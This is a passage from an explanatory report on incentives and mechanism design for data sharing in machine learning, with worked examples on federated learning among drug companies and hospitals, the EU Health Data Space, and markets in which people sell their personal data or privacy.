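The problem is milder in practice because real companies would hesitate to send absurd numbers. Dorner and colleagues also work out what happens when the noise is limited. With ten companies, if the noise can be as large as the typical error in an honest report, everyone adds that much and the squared error is 0.18. This is worse than the 0.1 they would get by reporting honestly, but much better than the 1 each would get alone. If the noise can be three times as large, the error is 0.53. A company could get the same effect without inventing anything by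 secretly leaving out some of its data. Leaving out a random three-quarters would make its report as inaccurate as adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.7.

Sabotage is also harder in real training than in this example. When a company distorts its updates over hundreds of rounds, the other companies compute their updates from the damaged model, so the saboteur can't recover a clean model by subtracting its own noise at the end. It would have to accept a worse model or train a clean one separately.

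### Charging companies for standing out

One remedy that Dorner and colleagues propose is to fine each company C times the squared distance between its report and the average of all the reports, where the server chooses C. The server then divides each company's fine equally among the others, so the net payments sum to zero.

In the example, the liar adds a random number with a standard deviation of 3 to its report. The average moves by a tenth of that number, so the report moves away from the average by the other nine-tenths, which adds 7.29 × C to the liar's expected fine. The lie also moves the average away from the honest companies' reports. Their fines rise by 0.09 × C each, and the liar receives a share of these increases worth 0.09 × C in total. Its net cost is 7.2 × C. The liar gains 0.09, or $90,000, from the lie, so it loses money if C is above 0.0125. At a C of 0.02, the lie costs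 $144,000.

The limit of 0.0125 does not depend on the size of the lie, because the gain and the fine both grow with its square. It also doesn't depend on the honest answer, which the server never needs. On average, an honest company receives as much as it pays in fines. Setting C does require knowing how much companies gain from harming each other. If a rise in rivals' errors were worth ten times as much to them, C would have to be ten times larger.

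The other remedy needs no money. The server sends each company the average plus random noise, which grows with the distance between that company's report and the average. An attempt to check the proof for this remedy by computer, with help from a language model, later exposed an error. A company that uses only its own data does not care how noisy the server's answer is, so it can lie without limit. The corrected theorem assumes that every company relies on the shared result at least a little. A fine can therefore deter a rival that joined only to do damage, but a worse model can't.

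For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove that a large enough C keeps the noise that companies add below any chosen level. The proof covers simpler models than neural networks, so they also ran simulations in which they trained a neural network on handwritten characters from 3,597 people. They treated each person as an agent and had a third of them add noise to their updates. These agents had an extreme motive to do harm, since their reward was the shared model's error minus their fines. Even so, once C was large enough, they earned the highest reward by adding almost no noise. Fines on honest agents stayed small. At the highest C tested, 90% of honest agents paid less than 0.006 on average over the whole run, while the largest noise level raised the model's error by about 0.04.

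In the same setting, Dorner and colleagues tried a standard defence, in which the server takes the median of the updates instead of the mean. This reduced the harm from a given amount of noise, but the saboteurs could do as much damage as before by adding more noise.

### Returning noisier data to companies that disagree

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) deals with a different kind of dishonesty, in which agents don't want to harm anyone but would rather invent data than pay to collect them. The mechanisms in the last two sections are vulnerable to this because they reward agents for the number of records they supply.

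Suppose ten companies want to estimate the same average. Individual records vary around it with a standard deviation of 10, and each record costs 0.001 to collect. A company's loss is its squared error plus its collection costs.

- A company working alone collects 316 records, for a loss of 0.63.
- If all ten collect 100 records and share them honestly, each has a loss of 0.20.
- If one of them submits 100 invented records and throws them away before calculating, it uses the other 900 for free. Its loss is 0.11.

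Under the mechanism that Chen and colleagues propose, the server treats each company as follows:

1. It picks 100 of the other companies' records at random and returns them unchanged.
2. It measures the difference between the average of these 100 and the average of the records that the company submitted.
3. It adds random noise to each of the remaining 800 records and returns those too. The standard deviation of the noise is the difference multiplied by a fixed number, which is about 16 in this example.
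4. The company combines its own 100 records, the 100 clean ones and the 800 noisy ones, giving less weight to the noisy ones.

| Difference from the sample | Noise added to each record | What the 800 records are worth, in clean records | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 16 | 224 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 32 | 71 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 80 | 12 | 0.47 |

Even when two companies are honest, their averages of 100 records typically differ by about 1.4, so honest companies also get noisy data. Their squared error averages 0.24, and collecting their records costs 0.10, for a loss of 0.34. That is 1.7 times the ideal loss of 0.20, and Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is never more than twice the ideal. It is still much lower than the 0.63 a company would have working alone.

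A company that invents its whole report without knowing the true answer may be so far off that the 800 records become worthless, leaving it with the 100 clean ones and a loss of 1.0. A more careful cheat might collect ten real records and invent 90 more with the same average. That average is only as accurate as ten records can make it, so the report tends to differ more from the sample than an honest one would. The company saves 0.09 in collection costs, but its loss rises to about 0.55. Honest reporting of 100 records is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

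The server can add this much noise only because companies weight the records properly. Chen and colleagues show that if the mechanism assumed a plain average, a company could use the better weights to get by with less data, leaving the others worse off.

### Honest differences and collusion

Both mechanisms penalize a company for reporting something far from what the others report, so they treat an honest company with unusual data like a liar. Suppose one of the ten companies in the first example works on an unusual class of molecules, and its honest estimate is 5 units away from everyone else's. At a C of 0.02, it pays about $400,000, nearly three times the liar's expected fine. Under the other mechanism, a difference of 5 would about double the company's squared error.

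Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that companies that expect to stand out may refuse to join, although their data may be just what the model needs. This is a serious objection for drug companies, because they collaborate to learn about molecules unlike their own. Engkvist told Amsen that the diversity of the data is the bottleneck. A fine for being different falls most heavily on the companies that add the most diversity.

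Collusion is the other weakness. When several companies shift their reports in the same direction, the average moves towards them, so each is fined less. Suppose two of the ten secretly agree to add 3 to their reports, and both correct for it afterwards. At a C of 0.02, each gains $320,000 from its rivals' errors and pays only $96,000. Dorner and colleagues expect their mechanism to withstand small groups, though they haven't proved it. In this example that takes a much higher C, and the higher C makes the fine on the honest but unusual company much larger:

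| Companies that collude | Smallest C that makes it unprofitable | Fine on the honest company that differs by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 0.067 | $1.3 million |
| 3 | 0.225 | $4.5 million |
| 4 | 0.8 | $16 million |
| 5 | None | |

A typical company gains about $900,000 by joining, but a fine large enough to deter two companies from colluding costs an unusual company more than that. If half the companies collude, the honest half pays as much as the dishonest half, so no fine can deter them. If six of the ten collude, the four honest companies pay the six colluding ones.

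Chen and colleagues found a harmless version of the same weakness. In another equilibrium, every company adds the same constant to its data and subtracts it from the final answer. This shows that comparing reports rewards companies for agreeing, whether or not their reports are true.

The mechanisms also conflict with the privacy protections that made the companies willing to train together. The server receives the records themselves in Chen and colleagues' mechanism and only updates in Dorner and colleagues', but the latter can't use secure aggregation because the server has to measure each update's distance from the average.

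### What the consortia rely on

The rules the consortia describe are contracts and entry checks. MELLODDY had its platform audited for privacy and security, and Lilly interviews applicants. In the AISB project, the companies agreed on data formats, quality thresholds and which structures to include, and each checked its own data against the agreement. A company could join a training cycle only after finishing security approvals and technical tests. The contracts settle who owns the model, and Apheris tests whether the trained model leaks private data.

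These checks would catch careless mistakes and some leaks, but they would not reliably catch a company that quietly distorted its updates. Each company can test the finished model on its own structures and might notice if the model was poor, but it could not easily tell whether a rival was responsible, or which one.

Contracts can work anyway, because these groups are small and their members want to stay in. In the example, lying gains a company $90,000, but expulsion would cost it a membership worth $900,000. It should therefore stay honest if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance of being caught, even if nobody sues. Unlike anonymous strangers on the internet, the companies also know each other's names, meet regularly and expect to work together again. AISB Bind has only four founders, and with so few members even Chen and colleagues' mechanism adds no noise and shares everything.

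Withholding data is probably a bigger risk than sabotage because it is easier. A company can hold back the structures from its most valuable programmes and still meet the agreed standard with the rest. Nobody else can inspect its data, and it gets the full model either way. A better rule might reward each company for how much its update improves predictions on the other members' test data. That would reward unusual data instead of penalising it, but it would need trustworthy test data, as the clearinghouse in the last section does.

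Some companies are trying to avoid the problem by producing new data that anyone can use. Engkvist suggests that this may be better than more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium that measures how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and publishes the results. A similar project, OpenBind, aims eventually to publish half a million structures of proteins bound to small molecules, about 25 times as many as the five AISB companies trained on. Outsiders can check published data for errors, which makes it harder for a company to mislead its rivals. But each company again has a reason to let the others pay, and the results of decades of private research remain private.

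## Hospitals: voluntary federations and a European duty to share

Hospitals are often not allowed to sell patient records, and few could afford a private consortium like the drug companies'. Bringing them into joint research therefore requires either a reward other than money, such as a better model or a place on a scientific paper, or a law that makes them share their records. Dozens of hospitals joined a voluntary federation on brain tumours, and the European Union will impose a duty to share from 2029.

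### A brain-tumour model from 71 sites

Glioblastoma is the most common malignant tumour that starts in the brain, but it is diagnosed in only about three in 100,000 people a year, so no single hospital sees enough patients to train a reliable model. Surgeons and radiotherapists need to know where the tumour ends, and outlining it by hand on MRI scans takes experts a long time. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) describe training a model to draw the outline, in what was then the largest federated learning study.

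They started from a public model trained on the scans of 231 patients from 16 sites. A preliminary federation then covered 35 sites and 2,471 patients, and the final one covered 71 sites and 6,314 patients. Six of the 71 sites only tested the model, and the others set aside a fifth of their patients for testing, so the final version was trained on scans from about 4,600 patients.

Pati and colleagues scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's:

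*score = 2 × shared volume / (model's volume + expert's volume)*

If the model marks 100 units of tissue, the expert marks 120 and the two areas overlap by 90, the score is 180/220, or 0.82. A perfect match scores 1.

| Part of the tumour | Public model's score | Gain at participating sites | Gain at the six test-only sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region highlighted by the contrast dye | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
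| Core, which surgeons target | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour, which radiotherapists target | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

A 33% gain on a score of 0.62 gives about 0.82. The paper's abstract reports a 23% gain for the whole tumour, but its results section reports 16%.

These gains show that more data helped, but the public model was a weak baseline. The four largest hospitals, which each had more than 200 patients, provided a stronger one. Each trained the public model further on its own scans, and the researchers combined the four models' predictions. The federation's model was not significantly better than this combination, which would have needed only one exchange of finished models instead of many rounds. Pati and colleagues still conclude that large sites can benefit from collaboration. They note that the four were specialist centres and that their models may have inherited some diversity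 from the public one.

Expanding the federation from 35 sites to 71 did not significantly improve the model either, although it more than doubled the number of patients. The preliminary model already differed from the experts about as little as the experts differ from each other, so there was little room for improvement. A federation can therefore succeed without persuading every hospital to join, at least for this task.

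One site trained on 46 patients' scans with faulty outlines. The organisers found the problem only after training, when they noticed the site's low scores. The shared model kept improving, probably because the site was small, but nobody knows how much better it would have been without those scans. Keeping scans on site made the mistake harder to find because the organisers could not look at them.

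### The Cancer AI Alliance

Unlike the brain-tumour federation, which produced one model, the Cancer AI Alliance in the United States is building a platform that its members can use for many projects. Four large cancer centres founded it in October 2024: Dana-Farber, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch's *Cancer centers launch Cancer AI Alliance to unlock discoveries, transform care* (2024) lists Amazon Web Services, Deloitte, Microsoft and Nvidia as the first funders. By the time the platform opened in October 2025, Google, Slalom and the Allen Institute for AI had also joined as supporters, according to Dana-Farber. Several of these companies sell computing services or chips, so they could gain customers if hospitals adopt the method.

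The platform uses federated learning, so each centre keeps its own patient data (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance*, 2024). Fred Hutch coordinates the work and contributes patient data that the American Hospital Association's *Fred Hutch helps lead AI collaboration to transform cancer research and care* describes as de-identified.

The alliance began with eight projects that drew on data from more than a million patients, and planned dozens more within a year. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) describes one project that aims to predict which patients will benefit most from targeted drugs and when they will need other treatment. Jeff Leek, the alliance's scientific director, said the platform could speed up discovery up to tenfold, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance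 debuts cancer research platform*. But in March 2026 Fred Hutch (2026) was still testing whether the platform speeds up research at all. So far the alliance has shown that four large centres can agree on a common system, but its effect on patients and discoveries is unknown.

### What a hospital gains and what it pays

Pati and colleagues published their trained models, so hospitals that contributed nothing can free-ride on the result. The only benefit reserved for contributors was credit, and the paper lists more than 250 authors. Research hospitals value authorship because publications help their staff win grants and promotions, but it doesn't depend much on how many scans a hospital supplied.

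Contributors may also get a model that suits them better. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, a follow-up to the brain-tumour study, explains that models often do worse in hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. A hospital that takes part ensures that the model has learned from its own scanners. Hospitals treating rare diseases have a more basic reason to collaborate. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a study of anal cancer, notes that patients are too few and too widely spread for ordinary methods to produce good evidence.

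The sites also benefited from the software they were given. In a survey after the brain-tumour study, 84% of those that trained the model liked the software and intended to use it in other work.

The main cost was people's time. Before a hospital could join:

- Its ethics board had to approve the use of the scans.
- Its security staff interviewed the organisers and could review the software, which was easier because the code was public.
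- Its technical staff had to find a suitable computer and test the connection to the server.
- Its experts had to learn a common way of outlining tumours, then check and correct the outlines that the software suggested.

Pati and colleagues say this amount of coordination will be a huge roadblock unless better tools can automate it. Questions from the sites led to many emails and calls, and undetected problems sometimes halted training.

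Much of this work is the same for a small hospital as for a large one. Suppose that approvals and set-up cost $20,000 and that checking each patient's outline costs $100. A hospital with 500 patients spends $70,000, or $140 per patient. A hospital with 20 patients spends $22,000, or $1,100 per patient, and its contribution barely changes the model, so it would do better to wait for the published version. Voluntary federations are therefore likely to attract large research centres, like the alliance's four members, and to miss the patients smaller hospitals treat.

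### The European duty to share

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space. It gives patients access to their own records and lets doctors in other countries read them. Its rules on "secondary use" require holders of health data to make that data available for research and other approved purposes.

The duty covers hospitals and other care providers, public or private, as well as health insurers, researchers, disease registries, drug and device companies and makers of wellness apps. It exempts individuals, including individual researchers, and firms with fewer than ten staff, though a country may include them. The data include patient records, insurance claims, genetic data, and data from medical devices, clinical trials and biobank samples.

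A company or university that wants to train a model on such data would go through these steps:

1. It applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each country must designate. It has to explain its purpose, the data it needs and who will use them.
2. The authority decides within three months. If it agrees, it issues a permit and asks the hospitals for the data.
3. The hospitals have three months to deliver.
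4. The authority normally makes the data available within another two months, in a secure processing environment, a computer system that it controls.
5. The applicant trains its model there and has to publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

The process up to step 4 could take eight months, or 14 if the authority uses the extensions the law allows for steps 2 and 3.

Approved purposes include improving care and scientific research, which explicitly covers training and testing AI systems. Only public bodies may use the data for public health, policymaking and official statistics. The law forbids using the data to set insurance premiums, decide on job offers or loans, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons.

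This system is closer to centralised training than to federated learning, because copies of the records leave the hospital. Only the people named in the permit can enter the secure environment, which logs what they do. The authority provides anonymous data if that is enough for the purpose. Otherwise it replaces names with codes and keeps the key. Users may take out only data that no longer relate to identifiable people, and the authority must check each download. A trained model will be harder to check than a table of averages, since models can memorise records. A country can also let a trusted hospital run its own secure environment, so the records need not go to the authority.

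### Opting out, trade secrets and fines

Patients can refuse to have their data used in this way at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. The refusal applies only to permits issued afterwards, so a project that already has a patient's data may continue to use them. Hospitals do not have to re-identify anonymised records to find a patient who has opted out. A country may also let public health bodies use the data of people who opted out, if the need is important and they cannot get the data another way in time.

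Patients in the brain-tumour study gave informed consent. The European law instead includes people by default, as Google's keyboard does, and most countries' consent rules will no longer apply to this use. Countries may still set stricter rules for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps. An opt-out system will probably gather far more complete data, but it will include many people who do not know they can opt out.

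A company cannot withhold data just because they contain trade secrets. It has to identify the sensitive parts and justify protecting them. The authority then decides what protection they need, such as a contract between the two companies or hiding some of the data from the user. If a serious risk remains, the authority must refuse access. This leaves a drug company with less control than it had in MELLODDY, where rivals never received its test results.

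A holder that breaks its duties faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If it deliberately withholds data or misses the deadlines, the authority can also charge it for each day of delay. Users who misuse data or try to identify patients face fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. A holder that repeatedly refuses to cooperate can lose the right to apply for others' data for up to five years, but must still supply its own. This partly resembles in-kind exchange, but the penalty applies only to refusal, so a hospital that collects very little keeps full access.

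### Would hospitals collect less?

The section on free-riding gives a theorem that free sharing does not raise data collection. That is a reason to worry about the duty to share, but the theorem assumes that agents collect data only to train models. Hospitals take X-rays to treat patients and will keep doing so whoever else may later use the images, so the duty is unlikely to reduce the number they take.

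The danger is greater for data collected specifically for research. Suppose a public hospital is considering a study that would follow 1,000 patients and cost €200,000. The data are worth €250,000 to the hospital if nobody else can use them, but only €180,000 if rivals get access after its first paper. Under the duty to share, the hospital would not run the study.

Fees only partly solve this. The authority may charge users for handling their applications and preparing the data, and it passes on the part that covers the hospital's preparation costs. If each copy costs the hospital €10,000 to prepare and it gets €10,000 back, sharing no longer costs it anything, but the study is still worth €20,000 less to the hospital than it costs. If ten users each paid another €5,000 towards collecting the data, the study's value to the hospital plus these payments would total €230,000, and the hospital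 would go ahead. The law's preamble rules out this payment for public bodies, whose fees should not cover the initial cost of collection. For other holders it mentions the marginal cost of collection "where relevant", although the article on fees refers only to compiling and preparing data.

The law relies more on timing. Researchers don't have to share data from a cohort, a group of patients they follow over time, until they first publish results from it, and companies don't have to share trial data until the trial has ended. This gives whoever paid for the data a head start, but it might tempt some researchers to delay their first paper. The preamble adds that a user who corrects or labels a dataset should return the improved version to the original holder free of charge. That helps the holder, but it gives the user less reason to do the labelling, since the holder should normally make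 the improved version available to others too.

If a government pays for the study, the hospital no longer needs to recover the cost from its own use of the data. The law requires publicly funded datasets to carry a label describing their quality, which should make it harder for hospitals to take the money and supply poor data.

### Dates and evidence

The law entered into force in March 2025, but its main duties start later.

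| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Most general rules apply, and countries must have named their access bodies |
| 26 March 2029 | The duty to share starts for most data, including patient records |
| 26 March 2031 | It extends to genetic and molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social and environmental factors |
| 26 March 2033 | Deadline for the European Commission's first evaluation, including the costs and benefits of research use |

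These dates appear to stand as of early December 2026. Henry-Eude's *European Health Data Space (EHDS) Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2026), a June presentation from the European Medicines Agency, describes continuing preparations and mentions no delay. By then, draft guidelines on fees, penalties, opting out and secure environments had been through public consultation. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed in December 2025, does not list the EHDS Regulation among the six regulations it would amend. The most recently adopted rules concern patients' care. Macdonald's *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (2026) reports on how patients and doctors will prove their identity from 2027, and Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026) covers a measure that lets people download their own records free of charge.

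Nobody has yet had to share data under the duty, so there is no evidence of what it achieves. Nobody knows how many patients will opt out, how long permits will take in practice, or whether researchers will collect less new data. Even the 2033 evaluation will be based on only two years of experience with research cohorts and clinical trials, where the effect on new data collection matters most.

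## Paying people for their data

Hospitals and drug companies that pool data get better models, but most people have no use for a model of their own. A few companies offer them cash instead. Neon, a phone app launched in September 2025, paid people to record their calls so that it could sell the recordings to AI companies. According to Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return*, it paid 30 cents a minute for calls to other Neon users, 15 cents a minute for calls to anyone else, and $30 for recruiting a new user. It capped call earnings at $30 a day.

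Eight days after its launch, Neon was second among the free apps in Apple's App Store, according to Aiello (2026), in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* At its peak, more than 75,000 people downloaded it in one day (Free Press Journal's *Viral iPhone App Neon Goes Offline After Major Security Breach*). TechCrunch reporters then found that any logged-in user could open other people's call recordings and transcripts, and see their phone numbers and the numbers they had called. According to Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered*, the founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down and told users about the pause but not about the flaw. He apologised a few days later and promised to pay users what they had earned, which they could not withdraw while the app was offline.

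Neon has since returned. Its maker, Neon Mobile, says in the App Store listing that it rebuilt the app with better security, and it now advertises pay only for calls between two Neon users. In the original version, the person on the other end of an ordinary call earned nothing. Neon said it recorded only its own user's side of such calls, but a user who asks "How was the chemotherapy?" still discloses somebody else's illness. The flaw also exposed the phone numbers of people who had never installed the app. TechCrunch found that some users had secretly recorded real-world conversations to earn more, according to 9to5Mac.

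### Why other people's data lower the price of yours

Economists call a cost that a deal imposes on outsiders an externality. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show in *Too Much Data* that when people sell their data, this externality also reduces what outsiders can charge for their own.

In a two-person example, a platform wants to estimate the same trait for Ana and Ben, such as how much each would spend on travel. Each trait has a variance of 1, and each person's data show their trait plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. Without any data, the platform's best guess of Ana's trait has an average squared error of 1. The information leaked about her is the amount by which data reduce this error.

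- If only Ana shares, the error falls to 0.5, so her data leak 0.5.
- If only Ben shares and their traits have a correlation of r, his data leak r²/2 about Ana. For r = 0.9 that is 0.405, and the remaining error is 0.595.
- If Ben shares and Ana then shares too, her data leak a further 0.595² / (0.595 + 1), or about 0.22. The total leaked about her is about 0.63.

Suppose Ana loses v dollars for each unit leaked and the platform gains one dollar. Once Ben sells his data, Ana loses 0.405v even if she doesn't sell hers. Selling hers raises her total loss to 0.63v, so she will accept 0.22v, the additional loss. Ben is in the same position, so the platform pays 0.44v for both people's data, less than the 0.5v it would pay for Ana's alone. When the correlation is above about 0.85, buying from two people costs less than buying from one.

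People can therefore sell their data even when the sales do more harm than good overall. If v is 2, privacy is worth twice as much to Ana and Ben as their data are worth to the platform. If their data were uncorrelated, the platform would not buy them. With a correlation of 0.9, it pays each of them $0.44 and makes a profit of $0.37, while each ends up $0.81 worse off than if neither had sold. At this correlation, the platform keeps buying until v reaches about 2.8.

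This result depends partly on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the platform gets whichever equilibrium it prefers. At a price of 0.22v, neither person selling is also an equilibrium, because anyone who shared alone would lose 0.5v. Without the assumption, the platform could still pay Ana 0.5v, enough to make her sell whatever Ben does, and then pay Ben 0.22v. That would be profitable for any v below about 1.7, so the problem would be smaller but would not disappear.

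The harm doesn't require such a close match between people. In another example from Acemoglu and colleagues, ten people value their privacy at 0.9 and ten others value it more highly. The correlation is 0.05 between members of the same group and 0.1 between members of different groups. By their formula, closing the market would certainly raise total welfare if the second group's value is above about 3.5. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A tax tailored to each person could solve it, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider that impractical. They find that a single tax rate on all data sales helps under some conditions.

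*Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network* (2020) cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal as a real example. About 270,000 people installed a personality-quiz app on Facebook, and the app also collected information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million people, or more than 300 for each person who installed it.

### Auctions for a limited loss of privacy

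Neon's users sell whatever they say on a call. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) describes a market in which people instead sell a loss of privacy, measured by epsilon from differential privacy. If someone could lose $1,000, for example because an insurer refuses to cover them, using their data at a small epsilon costs them at most about $1,000 × epsilon on average.

In their auction, a researcher with a fixed budget wants to know how many of n patients have an embarrassing condition. A hospital already has the answers, so patients can lie only about how much they value their privacy:

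1. Each patient names a price per unit of epsilon.
2. The auctioneer ranks the patients from cheapest to most expensive and finds the largest number, k, that the researcher can afford. Each of the k sells an epsilon of 1/(n − k), so the k-th patient's price divided by (n − k) must be no more than the budget divided by k.
3. All k receive the same payment. It is the budget divided by k, or the amount the next patient would have wanted, if that is lower.
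4. The auctioneer counts the cases among the k, adds half the number of patients left out, and adds random noise in proportion to n − k.

Suppose the researcher has $98,010 and there are 100,000 patients, whose prices are spread evenly from almost nothing to $1,000. The auction buys an epsilon of 0.001 from 99,000 patients and pays each of them 99 cents. The count is within 1,600 of the truth, or 1.6% of the patients, at least two times in three. An estimate ten times as precise would cost about ten times as much.

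Patients gain nothing by lying about their price. A patient who overstates it either gets the same payment or loses a worthwhile sale, and one who understates it to make a sale receives less than her privacy is worth to her.

The researcher can't save money by asking only a few patients. Ghosh and Roth prove that any method with an error of about 1% of the population must buy some privacy from at least 96% of the population, because the people left out might all have the condition or all be free of it.

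The price a patient asks can reveal private information. In Ghosh and Roth's example, Alice visits an oncologist and then asks much more for her privacy, which suggests that she has cancer. The auction pays patients for the use of their medical answers but not for what their prices reveal. Paying for both would mean compensating even the patients it turns away, since their prices affect who is selected and how much the researcher pays. Ghosh and Roth prove that if prices can be related to the data in arbitrary ways, no auction of this kind can ensure that no one is worse off for taking part and still produce a useful estimate.

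Two papers from 2012 avoid this result by changing the assumptions. Fleischer and Lyu, in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, also pay people for what their stated costs reveal, which works if the buyer knows in advance how costs tend to vary with the data. In *Take it or Leave it*, a surveyor approaches people at random and, without asking their costs, makes a fixed offer that each accepts or refuses. A refusal may still reveal something, so the paper also changes how it counts the resulting privacy loss.

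Neon's fixed rate per minute also meant users didn't have to name a price. But it attracted only people willing to accept 15 or 30 cents a minute, and Ghosh and Roth warn that such people may not resemble everyone else. A speech model trained on their calls might work less well for other people.

### Paying by measured accuracy

A fixed rate also pays people for talking, whatever they say. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) quotes a commenter who suggested that two friends could chat about made-up situations for an hour a day and earn $18 an hour each. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a buyer who can't judge the data directly pay for the quality of the model trained on it instead. The collector gathers data and trains a model, and the buyer measures its accuracy on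 test records the collector has never seen and pays a fixed amount per point of accuracy.

Suppose the lone hospital from the section on free-riding collects data for a buyer. Its model's accuracy is 95% minus 2/√m, where m is the number of records. Each record costs $2, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth $20,000 to the buyer. If the buyer could watch the hospital work, it would order 10,000 records and pay their cost. Because it can't, it pays the hospital a share of the model's value to the buyer, and the hospital collects records until the next one would raise its pay by less than $2.

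| What the buyer pays | Records | Accuracy | Payment | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of 10,000 records, if it could watch | 10,000 | 93.0% | $20,000 | $1.84 million |
| 29.6% of the model's value | 4,444 | 92.0% | $545,000 | $1.29 million |
| 2.5% of the model's value | 855 | 88.2% | $44,000 | $1.72 million |

The 29.6% comes from the formula that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues derive, which depends only on how quickly accuracy improves with more data. They prove that a buyer who uses this formula keeps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what it could keep if it saw everything. In this example the buyer keeps 70%.

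That guarantee is expensive here, because the hospital spends $8,900 and receives $545,000. A 2.5% share would suit the buyer better, but to choose it the buyer would have to know roughly what records cost. If they cost $2,000 each, a hospital offered 2.5% would refuse the job, while one offered 29.6% would still deliver a model with 65% accuracy. The 29.6% share works for any cost up to a limit, as long as some model can do the task well.

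One test record is enough. The buyer could pay $593,000 if the model classifies that record correctly and nothing if it doesn't. At 92% accuracy, the average payment is $545,000, so the hospital's best choice is the same. This assumes the collector cares only about average earnings. A company with many contracts might, but a person who depended on the money would not want to risk a whole payment on one record.

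With a larger test set, the buyer can come close to the ideal by paying only if the model reaches a target accuracy. The test set can still be much smaller than a training set, because the required size grows far more slowly with the model's complexity. The buyer must also know what accuracy is achievable, or the collector can pretend that an easy task is hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a buyer who doesn't know this does best to overpay for easy tasks and accept less data on hard ones.

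These contracts work better for paying a company than for paying a single caller. One person's calls would change a speech model's accuracy by far less than any test could detect. An AI company could pay Neon based on accuracy, but Neon would need another way to pay its users. It might base their pay on checks of sample calls, which would mean listening to those calls.

### Consent from people outside the deal

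Some places require everyone on a call to agree to a recording, and lawsuits over AI notetaking apps are testing how such rules apply to training data. A case filed in July 2026 against Granola alleges that its app recorded a woman's conversations without her consent and that the company uses recordings for training by default. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) notes that Granola's privacy policy says data cannot be removed from a model after training. Earlier cases targeted Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that early rulings in wiretap suits against AI vendors have largely favoured the plaintiffs.

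Asking both people on a call for consent would resolve the problem of recording it, and Neon's move to paying only for calls between its own users is a step toward this. But their consent would not cover what a recording reveals about people who are not on the call, or what a company infers about people similar to the callers. Malwarebytes also found that other Neon users could still record calls with someone who had deleted the app but not closed their account.

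Inferences about outsiders can help them as well as harm them. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, models a firm that shares what it knows about one customer with a second seller, which uses it to set prices for similar customers. Suppose an insurer can charge $300 or $100, and charges a customer $300 if it thinks more than a third of similar customers would pay that much. Data about Ana might raise its estimate for Ben from 30% to 36%, which increases his price to $300, and lower its estimate for Chloe from 38% to 32%, which cuts hers to $100.

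Sun finds that letting each customer refuse the use of somebody else's record in setting her price works better than either a free market or a ban. Ben would refuse the use of Ana's record, and Chloe would agree to it. Ben could use this right only if the insurer told him that it was using Ana's record and he knew whether that raised or lowered his price. Sun also notes that the problem disappears under perfect competition, because sellers then cannot raise prices for customers who would pay more.

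### Bargaining together

Ana and Ben get low prices because the platform deals with each of them separately. A data union could raise their prices by negotiating for them as a group. If neither sells unless both agree, either can prevent any leak by refusing, so they can each demand the full 0.63v instead of 0.22v. The platform would then buy only if v were at most 1, which is also when the sale benefits everyone taken together. Ghosh and Roth mention Kenneth Laudon's 1996 proposal for a national market in which people would lease out their information for a share of the revenue.

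Outsiders can undercut a union. Suppose Chloe's trait has a correlation of 0.9 with both Ana's and Ben's, and she sells her data on her own. The platform then already has 0.405 of information about each union member, and their data would add only about 0.29 more, so the union's minimum price falls by more than half. A union of drivers or patients would therefore need nearly all of them as members, or a law that binds the rest.

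Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that could work even if not everyone joined. It would alter each person's data before passing them on, so that the data revealed nothing about anyone else. In the two-person case, it could send the platform Ana's data minus 0.9 times Ben's, which is uncorrelated with Ben's trait. Ben would then lose no privacy by refusing to sell, so the platform would have to pay him the full 0.63v to sell his data too. A data trust, whose trustees have a legal duty to the people whose data they hold, could be the intermediary.

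However, the intermediary would need Ben's data even if he refused to sell, because it has to subtract them. It would therefore be another central party holding everyone's records. Altered data are also much less useful when people are alike. If only Ana sold, the platform would learn roughly 0.02 about her instead of 0.5.

### Low prices and poorer sellers

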